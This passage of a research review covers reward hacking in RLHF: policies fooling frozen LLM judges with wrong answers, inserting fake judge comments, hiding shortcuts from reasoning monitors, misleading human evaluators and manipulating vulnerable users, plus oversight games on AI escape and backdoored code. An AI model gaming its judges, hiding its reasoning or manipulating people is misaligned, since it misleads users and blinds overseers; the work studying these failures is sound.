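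The comparison may favour Answer-Only judges because the gold model was an Answer-Only judge from the same family and might share their mistakes. A different judge preferred the stories from Answer-Only training in 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories written at the peak of Answer-Only training began with the same line, and a gold model that rates such a policy highly may have weaknesses of its own.

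### Training directly on the comparisons

Some methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses a formula that gives the best policy for a given reward model and KL penalty. Reversing the formula turns any policy into a reward model whose score for an answer depends on how much more probable that answer has become since the start of training. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the human choices.

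Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO don't prevent overoptimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarizers with DPO and two related methods, using seven penalty strengths and models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, it often peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

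The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest overoptimized much less. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger judge. The experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from the effect of judge size, so it doesn't show that stronger policies exploit their judges less.

### When a KL penalty protects

The simplest protection is the KL penalty, with strength β. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Penalized policies got no higher gold scores than unpenalized policies that had moved equally far from the initial policy. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

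A penalty can also be too strong. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the penalty coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from below 400 to 1,122. These runs were short, so they may have ended before a weak penalty could do harm.

Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how common extreme errors in the proxy reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability of large values falls at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly. They prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy, while its answers are no better than the initial policy's.

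Suppose the starting policy writes an answer with an error of at least t with probability e^(−t) in a light-tailed case and 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case. A new policy writes such answers once in every t attempts, which raises its average score by about one point or more.

| Size of error, t | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Rényi cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
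| 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 9.2 |

In the light-tailed case, the policy needs about one nat of KL divergence to gain its extra point, however extreme the error. In the heavy-tailed case, it can reduce the divergence needed almost to zero by using rarer and more extreme errors. The last column shows the Rényi divergence of order 2, which increases much more than KL when a very rare answer becomes common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite in cases where a KL limit does not. Capping the score also works, since a judge that only marks answers right or wrong, for example, can't make an extreme error.

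Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that such policies exist, but ordinary training might not find them. The two open reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a KL penalty sufficient, because the errors may depend on quality. If light-tailed errors are independent of quality, weakening the penalty should keep improving the answers. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that experiment did depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large errors in both directions on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to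 overrated mediocre answers, so stricter selection eventually stops finding the excellent ones.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests another restraint, gradient regularization, which steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their weights change slightly. This method outperformed a KL penalty, most clearly when the reward model was weak.

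### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust answers on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

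Suppose five reward models score two answers. The first answer gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and the second gets 3 from every model. The first has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, because of a single high score. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second ahead, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average as a disagreement penalty also puts the second ahead, since it reduces the first answer's score to −0.5 and leaves the second's at 3.

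The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a different gold model and, in some runs, reversed 25% of its preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500 produced no overoptimization under either cautious rule, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning still overoptimized the cautious ensembles slightly, but a KL penalty of β = 0.01 stopped this without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be β = 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse.

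*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one formula, −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)), where r runs over the reward models' scores and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. A developer who lets the policy move further from its starting point should therefore combine the scores more cautiously.

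Eisenstein and colleagues are less optimistic about ensembles. They used human choices for two of their three tasks and trained 25 reward models of each size for each task, with five fine-tuning runs from each of five pretraining runs. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model picked the best of n answers, the others gave the chosen answers lower scores than it had, and the drop was larger for models from a different pretraining run. This supports the second prediction, that answers tuned to one judge score lower with another, and shows that the loss depends on how much the judges have in common.

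Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. Even so, some exploits worked on every member. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. Disagreement among the members can't reveal these flaws, because every member rewards them.

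## Frozen language-model judges of different strength

Developers can strengthen a language-model judge by switching to a larger or newer model, and researchers can check its verdicts on mathematics problems against known answers. Wang used such problems to test whether the speed and depth of exploitation depend on the judge itself (the judge account) or on the gap in ability between the judge and the policy (the gap account).

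### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Both had first learned to imitate 2,000 worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%.

The eight judges were open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four of them scored both policies, three scored only the smaller policy and one scored only the larger. Each judge read a problem and a proposed solution, without a reference answer, and had to decide immediately whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's response. At each training step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the algorithm reinforced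 answers that scored above the average for their problem. Training used no KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

Wang used four measures:

- *Judge AUC* is the chance, before training, that the judge scores a random right answer from the policy above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- The *fooled fraction* is (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀), where FPR is the judge's current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is its rate before training. It is 0 if the policy has made no progress in fooling the judge and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer.
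- *Onset* is the step at which the fooled fraction first reaches 0.5 and holds for a second measurement.
- The *plateau* is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training. The fooled fraction was therefore about (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81.

| Policy | Judge | Judge AUC | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before and after | Onset (step) | Plateau |
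|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47%, 58% | 192 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57%, 91% | 26 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60%, 88% | 44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59%, 94% | 25 | 0.85 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60%, 91% | 39 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62%, 100% | 19 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68%, 100% | 19 | 0.98 |
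| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 0.873 | 61% | 66%, 78% | 90 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.808 | 59% | 69%, 90% | 37 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 0.6B | 0.702 | 47% | not recorded | 30 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 0.697 | 44% | 65%, 93% | 46 | 0.80 |
| 1.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.677 | 43% | 78%, 99% | 21 | 0.97 |

(The onset of 192 is an estimate, because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before the fooled fraction reached 0.5.)

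### More acceptance without more accuracy

Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing, but the judges accepted more and more of the answers to those problems. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at first and 91% later, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Accuracy stayed flat under the 7B Qwen judge. Under the 1B OLMo judge, the smallest that scored this policy, accuracy fell to 2% while the judge accepted almost every answer.

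These curves lack the initial rise in quality seen when policies overoptimize learned reward models. To find out whether the policies could have improved, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so the judges' scores caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so even a perfect judge might not have improved it in a run this short. But a perfect judge would not have reduced its accuracy to 11% or less, as three of the actual judges did.

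A developer who watched only the training answers could have missed the problem. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the share of right answers during training rose at first, in one case from 23% to 47%. The policy picks each word at random according to its probabilities during training, but in the accuracy tests it always picked the most probable word. For the two policies under the 3B Qwen judge, accuracy with random picks rose by 13 and 23 points in the first 50 steps, while accuracy with the most probable words barely changed. The policies had mostly learned to give their most likely answer more consistently.

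The accepted wrong answers also did not look strange. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The larger policy got all three numbers right but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. Wang classified 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted. The first error was a bad plan (such as a missing step) in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misreading of the problem in 28. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the policies were not winning by writing longer answers.

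### Testing the two accounts

Stronger judges held up better, as the third prediction from games suggests. The rank correlation between plateau and judge AUC was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, but size did not predict the plateau across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

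To test the gap account, Wang chose two comparisons involving the 3B Qwen judge before running it. In the first, the 3B judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the smaller policy, while the 7B judge had 4.9 times as many as the larger policy, and the 3B judge also had the larger lead in measured skill. If the lead determined how long a judge lasts, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, the policy trained against it reached onset 3.5 times sooner, at about step 26 rather than step 90. That ratio is somewhat inflated because the 7B judge's plateau lies just below the threshold of 0.5 that defines onset. With a threshold of 0.3, the ratio was 2.6. The second comparison also went against the gap account, with onsets at steps 19 and 37.

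The two accounts are harder to separate across all twelve pairings. The plateau's correlation with the gap was −0.30, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but the difference could be due to chance. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Wang therefore states that twelve pairings cannot formally separate the accounts. One reason is that there were only two policies. Wang calculated the gap as the log-odds of judge AUC minus the log-odds of policy accuracy, so the gap is always the judge's AUC in log-odds minus one of two constants.

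All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, probably because its mistakes were harder to spot. A judge's AUC therefore depends partly on the policy it scores. Yet the larger policy didn't fool these judges more thoroughly. Its plateau was lower under three of them, although the difference was clear only under the 3B Qwen judge. Under the 7B judge its plateau was slightly higher, but that difference disappeared after Wang corrected for right answers that the scoring program had misread.

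Wang also tried one judge smaller than its policy, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The results showed no sign of a gap effect. The policy reached onset no sooner than under the 1.5B Qwen judge, and both plateaus were near the maximum. But the small judge came from a newer generation of models and was hardly weaker than the policy, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the policy's 61%. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a judge that is clearly weaker than its policy.

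### Judges weaker than the policy

Kenton and colleagues studied such a case with much larger models, training a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Unlike Wang's judges, this one reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and the reward averaged eight separate verdicts.

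With the judge as the only source of reward, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. When correct answers were rewarded instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opposing critic. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy was told to convince a judge who might be less capable, whereas Wang's policies saw only the problem, which may be one reason they never tried anything so blatant.

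Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge faster. This result fits both accounts because only the judge changed.

Another experiment cut the set of training problems to a fifth of its original size. The policy's skill at mathematics then carried over much less well to new problems, but its ability to get high scores from the judge carried over almost as well as before. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while each question needs its own mathematics. A developer can't detect this kind of overfitting by testing the policy on new problems with the same judge, because the policy can exploit the judge's errors on those problems too.

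Help from another model can make up for some of a judge's weakness. Adding a critic that argued against each solution raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept it from collapsing. When the policy could also reply to the critic, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critic alone. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited its word count. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one.

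Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put the gap account into mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. If the overseer's rating in that game is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven.

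The researchers had language models play four such games, then estimated how each rating changes with a model's general ability. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind in general ability, rather than in the game itself. In these estimates, the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models, each checking a slightly stronger one, using the number of links that works best.

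| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the exception, but a judge who flips a coin would succeed half the time.

These figures seem to support the gap account strongly, but the ratings behind them give less clear support. In Debate and Wargames, a model's rating against overseers hardly rose with its general ability, so a fixed overseer would do about as well against a stronger opponent as against a weaker one. More capable overseers did better. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often, but only because more of their flawed programs worked as intended. Overseers missed working flaws no more often when a stronger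 model had written them. In Mafia, however, more capable models were better at deceiving the other players.

Engels and colleagues instructed their models to evade oversight but did not train them against the overseer, so the results measure how well a model deceives an overseer without first practising on it. The adversary against KataGo would have scored badly on such a test before its training, and Wang's policies needed at least a dozen or so steps to have much success against even the weakest judges.

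### Ability that the judge does not use

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the same model served as policy and judge. It answered each GSM8K question four times, judged its answers without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. As the policy, it had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors to exploit. Over two rounds, acceptance by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

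Each model judged itself, so larger versions of the experiment strengthened the judge and the policy together. With the original model as a frozen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 44% to 93% at 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The 4-billion-parameter judge also ended at 89%. If only the judge's strength mattered, the 14B judge should have been the hardest to fool. This is weak evidence for the gap account, since each figure comes from 128 problems and all three rates ended near the maximum.

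Stronger judges caught more errors when the policy stayed the same. After training, the 4B model accepted 91% of its own wrong answers on the full test, while an 8B judge accepted 83% of them and a 14B judge accepted 77%. This agrees with the trend within Wang's families of judges, but even the 14B judge, at 3.5 times the policy's size, missed most of the errors.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* attributes the exploit to the judge seeing the proposed answer, which biases it toward that answer however able it is. The 4B model could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted 72% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Using the judge's independent solution as the training reward also prevented the exploit, but the policy's accuracy still didn't improve.

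This remedy depends on the judge's ability to do the task. The study also had judges pick the best of 16 programs, then ran the programs to see whether they worked. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, solving the problem first cut the difference between its acceptance rate and the true success rate from 38 percentage points to 23. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference rose from 59 points to 64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. In this study, greater strength therefore helped mainly when the judge had to solve the problem first. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it would not work for essays.

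The gap between acceptance and accuracy also depends on the policy's ability. When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by 9 points instead of 74. A judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong. As in the acceptance-rate example, a policy that can do the task has less to gain from deception.

Exploits carried over between judges to varying degrees. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, training against the 4B Qwen judge also raised the false-positive rates of judges from other families, from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. Wang showed a 3B Llama judge the answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but 7% to 36% of those that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges did. Errors that get past a stronger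 judge may be subtler and so more likely to get past others.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

A best response to a judge uses whatever flaw pays best, but a policy in training can only learn from the answers it happens to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first exploit from a pattern's *exposure*, which is

(the policy's rate of producing the pattern) × (the judge's false-positive rate on it).

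The expected number of times a pattern is rewarded at each training step is its exposure multiplied by the number of answers per step. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 5 times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The policy will probably learn the first pattern, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

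The judges in this study compared each answer with a reference, so they caught nearly all ordinary mistakes. That left 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as a lone opening bracket, that some judges mark as correct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce these answers at different low rates. They then ran reinforcement learning against seven frozen judges.

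The policy exploited a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two. Six further runs each started with two patterns, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from false-positive rate or from frequency. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. It also predicted the timing, since a pattern with twice the exposure took over in about half as many steps.

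The judge's largest flaw mattered more after the first exploit. In four two-pattern runs, the first exploit had the lower false-positive rate, and in three of them the policy later switched to the other pattern. Training moved toward the best response, but the policy first exploited the flaw it met most often.

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering an exploit. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally won, another pattern took over, and the first exploit came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. This is the fourth prediction from games, that repairing known failures leaves others. Penalizing the visible signs of an exploit can also hide it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally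 applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, but according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved about one time in six. The training algorithm gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge accepts fewer of the eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is 1.9 when q is 20%, typical of the hard problems, and 0.7 when q is 65%, typical of the easy ones. An exploit on an easy problem also competes with honest answers that the judge accepts just as readily.

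Without the preparatory training, the policy exploited nothing in three runs of 300 steps. It had produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so their exposure was about 70 times lower than the lowest exposure that led to a first exploit. The study is therefore much better evidence of which exploit comes first than of how often exploits arise naturally. Wang's policies didn't need this preparation, because their exploits were ordinary wrong answers. From the start of training, the smaller policy wrote about 13 wrong answers per step that the 3B Qwen judge would accept.

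Overall accuracy poorly predicted which judges would resist degenerate answers. One judge gave correct verdicts on 97.9% of ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it on the hard problems in all three runs. The model it was built from was right 93.3% of the time, and the policy exploited that model in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. Judge AUC was a better predictor in Wang's experiments, probably because the exploits there resembled the answers Wang used to measure it.

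Larger judges were not reliably harder to exploit either. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted the bracket on 85% of problems. The smallest judge, which had 0.5 billion parameters and was specially trained to compare answers with references, accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

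## Human evaluators with limited time and knowledge

People who grade a model's answers improve with practice, so they are not strictly judges of fixed strength. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of workers had more experience. The researchers' AI fact-checker scored 87.7%, and a developer can replace such a model with a more capable one. But the gains people make from practice need not keep pace with the policy's progress, so over several generations of models, human evaluators come close to being judges of fixed strength.

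### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks:

- In question answering, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for it. The 35 evaluators, who included teachers, editors and students, could consult the story but had only three minutes.
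- In programming, the model wrote a program to solve a set problem. The ten evaluators, mostly engineering and computer science students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

Each question-answering policy was trained against one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on 8,525 examples of the same task, and the other on 38,716 choices between chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison website. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The evaluators saw the answers only after training and did not know which version of the model had written them.

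| Task and reward | Change in evaluators' approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, general preference reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

In all three cases, evaluators approved of more answers after training, but accuracy did not improve. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points for the policy trained on general preferences.

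The false-positive rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each case. Error rates rose for over 70% of the people in each question-answering comparison and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result alone. But with so few programmers, the statistical evidence for the programming task is weak (p = 0.049).

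### Persuasion, harder outputs or a faulty reward

The policy may have learned what persuades people. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant passages. After training, they were consistent and supported by more believable made-up evidence. In one case the policy made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

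Evaluators may also have done worse simply because the work was harder to check. The questions were the same before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on both sets of arguments and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow them relied on a few tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. The programming experiment therefore doesn't separate learning to persuade from learning to write obscure code.

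The error may also lie in the reward that stood in for people's judgment during training. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than before. This shows that not every reward leads reinforcement learning to make mistakes convincing. However, the correctness reward for question answering ignored the written argument, so the training did not reward persuasive arguments.

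Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more specific fault. The training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, sounding plausible was almost the only way to score higher. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

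They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general preference reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used Llama 3.1 but cut the story as before, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the cuts and the missing stories as a realistic picture of evaluators who can't check everything. That is a fair description of some human grading, but the evaluators in this experiment had the story in front of them. The original result is therefore better evidence about transfer between judges, since arguments that a policy had tuned to a judge without the story also fooled people who had the story but little time to read it. It is poor evidence of how often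 training misleads people when the judge has the necessary information.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so the corrected policy's remaining mistakes might still have become more convincing. If they had become as convincing as in the original experiment, people would wrongly accept about 20% of all the policy's answers (70.2% of the 28% that are wrong). That is slightly less than the 24% before training (46.7% of the 51% that were wrong), even though each mistake would be harder to catch.

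The critics did not rerun the programming task, but they found that its training program cut about 35% of the prompts short and limited answers to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code.

### Ordinary preferences and user feedback

The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether a reward model built from ordinary preference data makes a policy's mistakes more convincing to people. In the original experiment, this kind of reward raised the false-positive rate almost as much as the task-specific one. In the corrected rerun, the policy learned to answer correctly from the same kind of reward, but nobody measured the reward's effect on people.

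There is better evidence that preference data rewards flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data released by the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths became more common in one of the paper's benchmarks.

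Feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid evaluators, because users rate answers to their own questions and may be emotionally involved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

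This limits how much protection varied judges can offer. Mixing opponents helped in laser tag because one policy had to cope with all of them. A policy that can tell its judges apart can learn a separate best response to each, and the harm to 2% of users would barely change an average over all of them.

### Critiques, evidence and suggested answers

The simplest way to help evaluators is to give them more time. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, but other studies suggest that time alone is not enough. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced contractors reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted mistakes. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes per example and could run the code, yet they found far fewer of the mistakes than CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia,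 Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

Critiques help people find more flaws. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person did so in 6% of cases. CriticGPT had also chosen which answers to recheck, so the difference reflects both better selection of answers and better judgment of them.

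Help makes a judge stronger for training only if it lowers the judge's false-positive rate, the share of the policy's own mistakes that the judge accepts. Overall accuracy can improve while this rate gets worse. Three studies measured both the overall effect of help and its effect when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers different parts of their AI's output. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, with explanations. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to safety, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous. The first two rows of the table cover only questions on which the AI had low confidence.

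| Task and help | Human accuracy without and with help | The same, where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, with search results and quotations | 69.3%, 73.3% | 61.5%, 64.0% |
| Mixed questions, with the AI's two likeliest answers | 28.4%, 38.3% | 5.3 points higher, not significant |
| Safety questions, with three candidate answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Safety questions, split into parts that the AI mostly filled in | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

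In the last row, people became slightly more accurate overall but caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Their accuracy in recognizing detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, and to 81.2% with the three candidate answers. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the changes. But a judge who adopts a model's opinion also misses the errors that model misses, and if the policy is a similar model, those are the errors it is most likely to make.

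Search results and quotations avoided this problem, perhaps because evaluators still had to reach their own verdict. When Jain and colleagues also showed the AI's reasoning and verdict, evaluators did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. The benefit also depended on the evaluators' skill. Once they had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

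Unaided people can still answer some questions that models get wrong, even where models are better on average. In Shi and colleagues' study, a three-person panel was right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Human and model errors also overlapped less than the errors of two models did. A perfect method of choosing between the panel and Sonnet would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The methods the researchers tried, which relied mainly on confidence, gained almost nothing on average. People and models performed about equally in this study partly because the researchers selected tasks on which models scored below 70%. On Xu and colleagues' broader set, human majorities scored 49.9% and GPT-5-mini 68.9%, and people corrected the model on only 8.9% of questions.

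Recchia and colleagues give a reason to expect this contribution to shrink. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people answering the questions they knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so this explanation fits the gap account.

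### Debate

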